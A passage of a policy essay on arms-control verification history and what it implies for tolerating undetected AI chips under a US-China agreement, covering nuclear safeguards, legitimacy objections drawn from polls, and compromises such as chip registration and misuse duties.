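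One of Dewey's two main examples was a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American intelligence had missed for about 18 months because nobody was looking there. The radar clearly broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. But Hafemeister, who worked on arms-control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, concludes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that it would not have given the Soviet Union a significant ability to shoot down American missiles.

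Another accusation, that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded a treaty limit on nuclear tests, turned out to be wrong. The 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their seismic waves. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three on the accusation, and President Reagan sided with the three that supported it. Those three had made too small a correction for the difference in geology between the Soviet and American test sites. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site. Demanding strict compliance can therefore turn a measurement error into a diplomatic dispute.

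By the end of 1987 the official meaning of "effective" verification had come close to Krass's "adequate". In a speech filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, defined it as being sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and finding out in time to respond if it had. He was defending the new Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide some, but it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed, and the missiles would otherwise be of little military use.

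The INF Treaty soon tested this reasoning. In 1990 the United States learned of 72 undeclared Soviet-made SS-23 missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, equal to about 4 per cent of the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. Washington accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith, but stayed in the treaty and later ratified a larger one on long-range weapons. Baker notes that the United States left the INF Treaty only after accusing Russia of a much more serious violation, secretly developing and testing a banned missile.

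The critics won a change in the definition. At the Senate hearings on the larger treaty in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's standard and added that verification should reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Small violations still did not require a response, but someone had to keep track of them.

This history gives some support to both sides of the argument over chips. Lesser violations helped to end American support for SALT, as critics of a high tolerance would expect. The INF Treaty survived similar violations, probably mainly because Reagan and his successor wanted it, whereas Reagan had never liked SALT. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a 2003 handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says that even small or accidental violations can look dangerous between enemies, while parties that trust each other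 need much less verification.

### The test ban that left out underground tests

In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The talks ended in 1963 with a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to explain why.

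In 1958, instruments could detect an underground nuclear explosion from far away, but they could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could identify 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. In doubtful cases, inspectors would have to visit the site to look for signs of a test.

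The two governments could not agree on how many visits to allow. In 1959 American officials discussed 100 a year, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission thought even that might be too few. The usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20, enough to cover a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States came down to seven in February 1963, while the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. President Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five.

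A sample of 20 covers a fifth of the events, so there are about 100 events a year. The table shows the chance that inspectors choosing at random among them would visit the site of at least one secret test.

| Inspections a year | If one event is a secret test | If ten are secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

None of these quotas would reliably catch a single test, though even a quota of three would have some chance of exposing a long series of tests. The actual chances of detection were better because intelligence could direct inspectors to the most suspicious events. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both three and seven reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical calculations.

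The technical evidence was also partly wrong. After a series of American tests in 1958, air force analysts reported that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. If the true number of doubtful events was half their estimate, three or four inspections would have covered as large a share as seven.

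The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected to inspections on the grounds of espionage. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that he often said three inspections a year were enough and any more would amount to spying. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A telegram published by the State Department records that he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections when American and British negotiators arrived in Moscow in July 1963. The negotiators replied that their governments would accept a ban that left out underground tests and required no inspections. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

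The treaty worked where compliance could be verified. The three original signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and 108 countries eventually signed. But the two superpowers then carried out well over a thousand tests underground, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the arms race by making such tests routine. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed only in 1996 and is still not in force.

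This case supports a frontier-only target in one respect, because the parties got a useful treaty by leaving out what they could not agree to inspect. It also shows a drawback of leaving something out permanently. France and China refused to sign and called the treaty hypocritical, though they objected more to superpower privilege than to gaps in detection.

The treaty's exemption also went further than a tolerance would, because it made underground tests legal. A tolerance for missing chips would only mean that inspectors might not find them or act on them. The negotiators had considered something closer to a tolerance in 1960, when they nearly agreed to ban larger underground tests and put smaller ones under a moratorium that no one could fully verify. They failed to reach that agreement after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

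### The significant quantity and missing plutonium

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, comes from a 1967 report by United Nations experts. The agency adopted the figure in the 1970s on the advice of a standing group of specialists. It allows for the plutonium a state would lose while making the core of its first bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

Critics say the number is too high because a skilled designer needs less. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that the IAEA should cut it from 8 kilograms to 1, but the IAEA has not changed it.

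A lower significant quantity would not have changed what inspectors could find at the largest plants. Measurement errors there could already hide a loss of 33 significant quantities, and the same loss would have counted as 264 under Cochran and Paine's figure.

Two plants showed how large the discrepancies could be. In 2003 Japan announced that 206 kilograms of plutonium were missing from the accounts of its reprocessing plant at Tokai, about 3 per cent of everything the plant had separated in 25 years. After recalculating, officials reduced the gap to 59 kilograms, still more than seven significant quantities. At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed chamber, and operators took roughly eight months to notice. Nobody had stolen anything in either case, but nobody could have proved that from the accounts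 alone.

The IAEA responded by treating its detection targets as goals and adding other safeguards at these plants, such as cameras, seals and more frequent measurements. It also requires each facility to list the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material, and compares these lists with what its inspectors measure, as Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Krawec proposes a similar hardware inventory for data centres, where inspectors could simply count the items, but thinks it is unlikely in the near future because no international body has the authority to demand one.

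Governments have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits most states not to acquire nuclear weapons, despite this very high effective tolerance at a few plants. They extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, five years after Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its goals at those plants. Baker also finds no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under IAEA safeguards, which is encouraging, although a successful diversion might never have become known.

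States that wanted a bomb usually built secret facilities. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did so under IAEA safeguards, and routine inspections missed the facilities. The safeguards agreements of the 1970s concentrated on declared sites. Their negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret sites, and thought most states would not be able to build a complete fuel cycle. They also doubted that governments would let inspectors search freely, and the IAEA had no good method of searching.

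This changed after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned that the country had come close to building a bomb, partly through work in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. The IAEA started using powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples, and drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors much wider access. The protocol applies only to states that accept it, and evaluating whether a state has secret sites remains slow. For 2021, the IAEA had still not finished that evaluation for 60 of the 132 states with both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol.

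The safeguards record therefore gives more support to a frontier-only target than to a very low tolerance for errors in the accounts. Large errors did not destroy the NPT, and the failure that forced a reform involved an entire weapons programme outside the accounts. The equivalent for chips would be a large hidden data centre. But the IAEA's founders trusted for about twenty years that someone else would find undeclared sites, and the record is also a reason not to repeat that with chips.

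### The Small Quantities Protocol

The IAEA also has a formal exemption for states with very little nuclear material. Most countries have no reactor, and inspecting them all would waste money. From the 1970s the agency therefore offered them a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspended most of their safeguards obligations. To qualify, a state had to have no nuclear material in a nuclear facility and stay within low limits on what it held elsewhere, such as 1 kilogram of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

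The limit for plutonium was an eighth of the significant quantity. The limit for natural uranium was higher in relative terms, because the IAEA counts 10 tonnes of it as one significant quantity. A state would have to enrich the uranium or use it in a reactor to make plutonium before it could build a bomb, so the agency expected to have time to react.

The weakness was that the IAEA could not check whether a state qualified and had to rely on the state's own statement. A state with the original protocol did not have to send an initial list of its nuclear material, and the IAEA had no right to make routine inspections. The state also did not have to report a new nuclear facility until six months before nuclear material arrived there.

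In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors accepted that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and changed the standard text. The new version allows inspectors to visit and requires a state to report its nuclear material and to tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. A state that already has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, can no longer use the protocol.

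States had to accept the new text one by one, and some took many years. Saudi Arabia obtained the old version in 2005, a few months before the change, and kept it while building its first research reactor. It didn't agree to give up the protocol until 2024.

Of the four cases, this one best supports critics of a high tolerance, because the IAEA itself decided that it had exempted too much. However, the board kept the exemption and still inspected small holders less closely than countries with reactors. It asked small holders for a declaration and obtained the right to check it, which added little burden. Krawec also describes a scheme under which states voluntarily tell the IAEA about transactions too small for the compulsory rules.

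The equivalent for chips would be to require small owners to declare them without inspecting every owner. A false declaration would be a violation and would give inspectors grounds to act if they discovered it, but the requirement alone would not reveal who had lied.

### Separate rules for theft and radioactive sources

IAEA safeguards are meant to reveal whether a government is diverting nuclear material to weapons. A separate set of rules, usually called nuclear security, covers theft and sabotage, and each state is responsible for protecting its own sites.

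The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980), the main treaty on the subject, sorts material into three categories. The strictest protection starts at quantities far below the IAEA's significant quantity.

| Plutonium | What the amount means |
|---|---|
| 8 kg | The IAEA's significant quantity |
| 4 kg | The US Department of Energy's figure for one weapon |
| 2 kg | The strictest category of physical protection starts here |
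| 1 kg | The significant quantity Cochran and Paine proposed |
| 15 g | The lowest category of physical protection starts just above this |

Guards must therefore lock up some quantities of plutonium that are far too small for inspectors to notice missing from their accounts. In August 1994, German police seized 363 grams of plutonium from a passenger's luggage at Munich airport after an undercover operation. That was less than a twentieth of a significant quantity, and inspectors could not have noticed a loss that small from the accounts of a large reprocessing plant.

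Nuclear safeguards do not cover radioactive sources such as the caesium-137 used in hospitals and factories, which cannot fuel a nuclear bomb but could contaminate a city. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine containing about 93 grams of caesium chloride. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. A state could account for all its uranium and plutonium and still not prevent such an accident. The IAEA has a separate, legally non-binding code of conduct for these sources, which states approved in 2003.

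Frontier-only accounting closely resembles this division of labour, in which one system is meant to detect diversions large enough for a government to build a weapon, and others deal with small quantities held by criminals. Few people argue that the NPT is illegitimate because its inspectors do not look for stolen caesium.

But the second set of rules is weaker than the first. The 1980 convention's protection requirements originally covered only material in international transport. Governments agreed in 2005 to extend them to material in domestic use and storage, but the amendment took effect only in 2016. The IAEA sends experts to review a country's nuclear security when its government invites them, but has no general right to inspect it. The nuclear example shows that a treaty can leave small quantities to other controls, but not that governments will make those controls good enough.

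### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies more scrutiny to more dangerous chemicals. UNIDIR explains that nobody could keep track of every chemical with a possible use in weapons, so the negotiators put the most worrying ones on three lists, called schedules. The first contains chemical weapons and their closest precursors, and a state may keep no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as research. The third contains chemicals that industry uses in large volumes, and a plant has to declare its production only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year.

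Even these limits are far above what a terrorist needs. Dewey gave 500 tonnes as the amount of chemical agent that would matter militarily in Europe. In 1995 members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with a few litres of impure sarin. The convention deals with such groups by requiring governments to write its prohibitions into their criminal law. The convention's example supports stricter limits for the most dangerous items, but it gives no reason to think that international inspectors could find a few litres of poison.

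The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no standing inspection system. Daley, citing work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains that biology is hard to verify because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and it may be in a factory full of legitimate trade secrets. Talks on an inspection protocol also ran into disputes over commercial confidentiality, defence research and export controls, and collapsed in 2001.

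The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme. The United States accused it of violating the treaty in the 1980s, but Moscow admitted the violation only in 1992. The treaty had no means of detecting even a violation that large, and it failed to stop it. This is a strong argument for being able to detect large violations, as frontier-only accounting would, but it offers little evidence about whether small ones must be detected too.

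### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mainly on physics. Since 1945, better designs have reduced it from about 6 kilograms to perhaps 4 or less. But the computing power needed for a given AI ability has been falling about threefold a year. If the significant quantity of plutonium had fallen that fast, it would have dropped from 8 kilograms to about 300 grams after three years and 33 grams after five.

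Nuclear treaties became easier to verify over time. In 1958 scientists expected to identify most underground tests down to five kilotons. By 2003, according to Burr and Montford, monitors could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability. The size of a militarily useful test had not shrunk to match, so the argument over three or seven inspections mattered less. With chips, the quantity that matters may fall faster than inspectors can reduce the smallest quantity they can detect.

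Daley warns that better algorithms could make a limit on training compute obsolete, and Baker suggests updating such limits. Nuclear history suggests that such updates would be slow if they needed every government's consent. The amendment on physical protection took 11 years to come into force. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 177,000 in that time.

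A hidden cluster of chips is also easier to use than a hidden missile. Nitze could tolerate a few secret missiles because the Soviet Union would have had to test them and train crews where American satellites could see. The owner of a hidden data centre can train a model there without doing anything as visible. Copies of the model can then run elsewhere, so finding the data centre after training may do little good.

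"Militarily significant" may also mean something different for AI. Krass's standard assumed that neither superpower could gain much from a small secret advantage, because each could already destroy the other. Daley warns that an AI race might give the leader a lasting monopoly. If governments believe that, one hidden project could matter more to them than hundreds of hidden missiles did, and they would want the tolerance for undetected chips to be well below the number such a project needs.

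## The objection that a high tolerance costs an agreement its legitimacy

A tolerance can be low enough to rule out a hidden frontier project and still be too high for governments or voters to accept. Legitimacy here means acceptance that an agreement deserves compliance and support. It is separate from effectiveness. Even if inspectors did everything a treaty required, a government could still leave it or a parliament could refuse to fund it.

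Nobody seems to have set out the objection in full in print. Daley comes closest, in an argument about how opponents exploit the uncertainty that monitoring leaves behind. The rest is a reconstruction, which draws on polls, government positions and what analysts have written about related problems. A high tolerance might cost an agreement support in four ways:

- Rival governments might doubt each other's compliance.
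- Domestic opponents might call the agreement unverifiable.
- States without frontier AI might see rules that protect the leaders.
- The public might see an agreement that ignores the harms it fears.

### Doubt between rivals

The argument from rivalry depends on three assumptions: that a state will limit its own AI development only if it believes its rivals are doing the same, that a high tolerance lets a rival hide thousands of chips without consequences, and that the rival could gain an important advantage with them.

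Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. The two governments start with little of that confidence. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), they had held no official AI talks since 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them, but by September officials were fitting AI into a meeting about trade. In November the presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

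The confidence a state needs depends on what it could lose. Suppose it gains *B* from mutual restraint, compared with racing, and loses *L* if it holds back while its rival cheats. If *p* is the chance that the rival is cheating undetected, restraint is better than racing when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *B*, the state has to be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival is complying, but if *L* is a ninth of *B*, restraint is still better even when the chance of cheating is almost 90 per cent.

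The objection is weak if the hidden chips could not do much, and the tolerance is set below what a frontier project needs for that reason. It becomes strong when governments disagree about how many chips such a project needs. A state that thinks its rival has stolen a frontier model's weights will expect several thousand chips to be enough, and will see a tolerance of 10,000 as dangerous.

A separate tolerance for each country would make the problem worse, because Scher and Thiergart warn that allies could combine their hidden chips through distributed training. If ten allied states could each hide 10,000 chips without triggering an alarm, they would have 100,000 in total, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Their rivals would add the allowances together, so the parties would need to agree on a limit for the whole alliance.

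Daley notes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If the leading state expects to win the race outright and keep its lead, *B* is negative and that state will refuse to join at any tolerance.

### Opponents at home

Governments also have to persuade their own legislators, armed forces and intelligence agencies to support the agreement. An official tolerance of several thousand chips gives its existing opponents a number to attack. The objection assumes that these attacks would work and that a lower tolerance would prevent them.

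Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size. To check the declarations, monitors would want data on each country's chips, networks and workloads. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power or how a laboratory organises its research, so each government would limit what it handed over. That would leave some doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents would cite to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard would require more intrusive monitoring, which would increase the fear of spying and lead governments to restrict data again.

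Better monitoring software would not necessarily settle this objection. Software that can recognise a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from innocent data, including data that a rival has stored for years. So a government deciding what data to share has to consider what future software could extract from it.

Daley's account of the politics draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a ban on all nuclear tests pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but whether the test stayed hidden also depended on the geology, the construction work and the other signs it would produce. Opponents chose the assumptions that most favoured a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Daley expects disputes over computing limits to include "killer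 amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", alongside some challenges that expose real defects.

This supports the claim that opponents would exploit a high tolerance, but not the claim that a low one would protect the agreement. From the first day, a limit of 16 chips would require a very high standard of proof and the intrusive access that governments fear. Opponents could still say, correctly, that inspectors were unable to meet that standard.

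The Iran nuclear deal shows that strict inspection can do little to protect an agreement from its opponents. Iran accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief, and the deal took effect in 2016. The first Trump administration left it two years later, partly on the grounds that its inspection and verification were insufficient (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Supporters of the deal called that false. The administration also thought Iran had conceded too little for what it received, so better verification alone would probably not have kept the United States in.

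American opposition to a chip agreement might likewise start from a fear of losing the lead in AI rather than from missing chips. A Politico poll summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) found that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead, and Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". People who feel this way would take an accusation that China was hiding chips very seriously, even if the number was too small to matter.

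### States without frontier AI

A third group of governments, those with no frontier developers to protect, might object that a high tolerance lets the leading states hide more chips than most countries own, while the agreement stops anyone else from catching up. Their support matters because, as Daley points out, a working agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips, cloud services or part of a distributed training run.

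The evidence for this is indirect. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. China has strong AI companies of its own, but a country with none might also reject a deal that keeps it in last place.

Attitudes to AI also differ between countries. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, often because they expected economic growth and better opportunities. Governments in the more optimistic countries may care more about access to AI than about how many chips are missing in America or China.

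A lower tolerance would not give these states access, and it could bring inspectors into universities and hospitals in countries where nobody is building a frontier model. How the parties express the tolerance matters more to these states. If it were 0.1 per cent of each country's stock, a country with 10 million chips could lose 10,000 before anyone acted, but one with 20,000 could lose only 20. Setting the same number of chips for every country would avoid this unfairness.

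### The harms people fear

The best evidence for the objection comes from public opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so autonomously. Fifty-two per cent chose people and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. Frontier-only accounting would leave misuse by people, the more common worry, to other controls.

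Specialists have similar priorities. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of practitioners, found that 72 per cent put adversarial misuse among the top three threats to the United States, more than chose any other threat. Governments have misuse on their agenda too. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Trump and Xi's decision to restart talks raised hopes of a consensus on three risks: biological weapons made by non-state groups, hackers crippling national infrastructure, and AI models going rogue. The first two are forms of misuse, and only the third is mainly a frontier problem.

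But the Quinnipiac question forced people to choose, and many fear both. In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will harm people on their own. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a September poll for the AP-NORC research centre, in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. An agreement to stop frontier development would address that concern directly.

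The AP-NORC poll found equally strong support for protecting workers, but no tolerance for missing chips, however low, can protect them. Many people want a slowdown for reasons of this kind. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five differently worded national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In the LessWrong post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) describes friends who know little about AI safety but support a slowdown because of jobs, and lists cyberattacks and inequality among other common reasons. An agreement could win these people's support and then lose it when the harms that worried them continued.

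These polls measure what people fear, not how they would judge a treaty that tolerated missing chips or whether a stricter count would reassure them. Most misuse needs very few chips, so a government that advertised a low tolerance as protection against misuse would be misleading the public.

A frontier-only target relies on AI companies' weight security and deployment safeguards to handle misuse, yet Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. But 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, so the public might trust these controls more if someone else checked them.

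### Promises that inspectors can keep

The main reply to the objection is that a low tolerance commits inspectors to finding every small hidden cluster, which they cannot do. Police and journalists would occasionally uncover one that the inspectors had missed. Such discoveries would be less embarrassing under a high tolerance, because the agreement would never have promised to find clusters that small.

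A low tolerance would do further damage by causing false alarms. In the earlier example of a register with 20 million entries, mistakes gave the count a standard deviation of 141 at best. With a tolerance of 16, those mistakes alone would set off an alarm in about 45 per cent of updates. With four updates a year and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 91 per cent. With a tolerance of 10,000, false alarms would be extremely rare even if the standard deviation were 2,000.

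A hostile government might accuse its rival of cheating before inspectors had cleared a false alarm. After several false alarms, people might also ignore a real warning.

A narrow promise might earn more trust because inspectors could keep it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside laboratories and data centres could make it extremely difficult to run unapproved training unnoticed. This applies to known sites, and finding hidden ones is harder. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "No hidden site has enough chips for a frontier project" is much closer to such a claim than "no chips are missing".

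Who does the checking also matters. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. States inspected each other under 95 per cent of the bilateral ones, but 47 per cent of the multilateral ones relied on an institution's inspectors. They conclude that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral inspectorate's findings as political.

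A weakness of this reply is that a successful halt produces no event for voters to notice, while a cyberattack makes the news. Voters may therefore blame the agreement for an attack it was not meant to prevent, and give it no credit for halting frontier development.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that an agreement between China and America could fit on one page. If the parties left the tolerance out of such an agreement, as some politicians might prefer, they would have to argue about the number after the first discrepancy, when each would have an interest in a particular answer. Daley recommends stating the remaining uncertainty in advance, so that opponents find it harder to change the standard later.

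### Two hundred chips and a cyberattack

Imagine that the parties sign an agreement with a tolerance of 10,000 H100s. A year later, police investigating a serious cyberattack on an electricity company find that the attackers ran their AI model on 200 undeclared H100s.

Inspectors would have had little chance of finding the 200 H100s first. The chips would fit into two shipping containers, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units of the kind such containers use. At the rates used earlier, the chips could make about 86 attempts a day at the simulated network attack, but would need about 40 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

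The agreement has not failed by its own terms. The hidden chips amount to 2 per cent of the tolerance, and officials can truthfully say that nobody could have built a frontier model with them. If the limit had been 16 chips, the agreement would clearly have failed, because the attackers had more than twelve times that number. Neither limit would necessarily have prevented the attack, because the attackers could have rented 200 H100s at $4 an hour each, or about $19,000 a day in total, though they would have left records with the cloud company.

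The frontier-only answer is accurate but would probably satisfy few people. The electricity company's customers would want to know who was responsible and what would change, and officials could only tell them that preventing misuse was someone else's job. Three compromises would let officials say more.

### Registering every chip

The parties could require owners to register every data-centre AI chip but treat missing chips as a possible violation by a state only when they numbered more than 10,000. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* supports the registration part of this design. It recommends a fairly low registration threshold because a registry would cost little to manage. Governments could also extend oversight to more of the registered chips later if those chips proved more dangerous than expected.

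This design is a good answer to the charge that the agreement licenses cheating, because the tolerance no longer gives anyone permission to hide chips. An owner who hides one chip breaks the law even if no government accuses another of cheating, just as a driver slightly above the speed limit breaks the law even if the police ignore it. National authorities would follow up small discrepancies, and the international body would step in when they added up to something larger.

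The register would not reveal owners who stayed out of it, and opponents could see from its regular updates how many chips were missing. The treaty body would therefore need to publish the expected number of clerical errors next to each total of missing chips, and explain the difference between the two before a dispute arose.

The owner of the 200 chips has broken the registration rule. The state where the chips were found has not violated the agreement unless it helped to hide them or obstructs the investigation. Officials cannot claim that the register worked, but they can use the chips' serial numbers to trace the first buyer and look for other chips that took the same route.

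They can also use the discovery to estimate the total number of hidden chips. If investigators usually find a quarter of hidden chips, which was Epoch AI's central assumption for smuggling, 200 discovered chips suggest about 800 in total. The total would reach 10,000 only if investigators found no more than one chip in 50. One case is far too little evidence for a reliable estimate, but a series of similar discoveries could justify an alarm even if no single cluster came near the threshold.

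Someone still has to raise that alarm, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states rarely demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. They propose automatic triggers based on unusual computing data. A rule that started an inspection whenever the estimated total passed 10,000 would work the same way, so a small state would not have to accuse a large one.

### Binding duties on misuse

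Another compromise would keep the high tolerance but add other controls to the agreement. Each state would have to enforce minimum security standards for model weights, restrict the release of dangerous weights, screen DNA orders and help investigate attacks. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a similar combination for the United States, with better information on chip sales, security guidelines for model weights and work with China on verification. These are national policies, not treaty duties, but they show that one programme can cover these subjects.

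This design is the best response to the polls because it addresses the harms people fear without relying on a chip count, which can't prevent them. It also fits IST's finding that specialists see the most serious gaps in defence as institutional, such as slow responses, unclear laws and poor coordination. Governments can fix those gaps by agreement more easily than they can find a container full of chips.

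However, each extra duty is one more thing the parties must negotiate and could violate. Stolen weights leave no gap in an inventory, so rivals would have new grounds for suspicion. Restrictions on open-weight models could also alienate states without frontier developers, which may rely on those models for affordable access to AI. The parties might need to offer these states access to closed models in return, or restrict only open-weight models above a high level of capability.

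Responsibility for the attack with the 200 chips would depend on where the attackers got their model. If they stole it from a company with poor security, the state that supervised the company may have failed in its duty. If a developer released the weights in breach of the rules after the agreement was signed, the developer's government would have to answer for it. But the attackers may well have used an open-weight model released before the agreement. Then no state would have broken the rules on releasing or protecting models, and officials would have to admit that the agreement came too late to control that model.

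Even so, officials could say what the agreement required next. The state where police found the chips would have to help the investigation, and other states would have to warn their own electricity companies and check that the companies had fixed the same weaknesses. If the release rule had held, officials could add that the attackers had been limited to a model at least a year old. This would give the public evidence that the agreement's members took misuse seriously.

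### A tolerance that falls on a schedule

The parties could also start with a high tolerance and promise to reduce it as the records improved. This would answer critics who feared that a temporary concession would become permanent. A schedule could lower the tolerance as algorithms improved, too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change on cycles of six to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. An agreed schedule would avoid a new negotiation each time.

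The table compares a tolerance that halves each year with the number of H100s needed to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days, assuming better algorithms keep cutting that number to a third each year.

| Years after signing | H100s needed to match the run | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,250 |

If the parties halved the tolerance every year, it would still become too high to protect against such a project in just under three years. To keep the original margin, they would have to cut it by two-thirds each year, to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two. Inspectors may not improve that quickly. If the detection floor stayed near 10,000, they could not verify even the first reduction, and opponents would know in advance when the commitment would fail.

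The parties could instead make each reduction depend on tests. A trusted team would hide clusters of the proposed size, and the tolerance would fall only if inspectors found them. Inspectors would have to find all of about 29 test clusters to show with 95 per cent confidence that they could find at least nine in ten. Daley suggests rules to make such tests more credible, including agreeing in advance on what a cheat could do, disclosing who paid for the tests and having independent teams repeat them. If inspectors kept failing, governments would learn that the tolerance was becoming unsafe while they still had time to respond, for example by restricting research into better algorithms.

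A schedule for lowering the tolerance would do little to help officials answer questions about the 200 chips. The tolerance after one year would be 5,000 chips, so the agreement would not have failed. If the tolerance kept halving, 200 missing chips would remain within it for more than four years after the attack. The electricity company's customers would have good reason to be dissatisfied with a promise that the limit would eventually reach that level. A falling tolerance mainly reassures rival governments that fear a hidden frontier project. People worried about misuse would benefit more from the duties to secure models, share warnings and investigate attacks.
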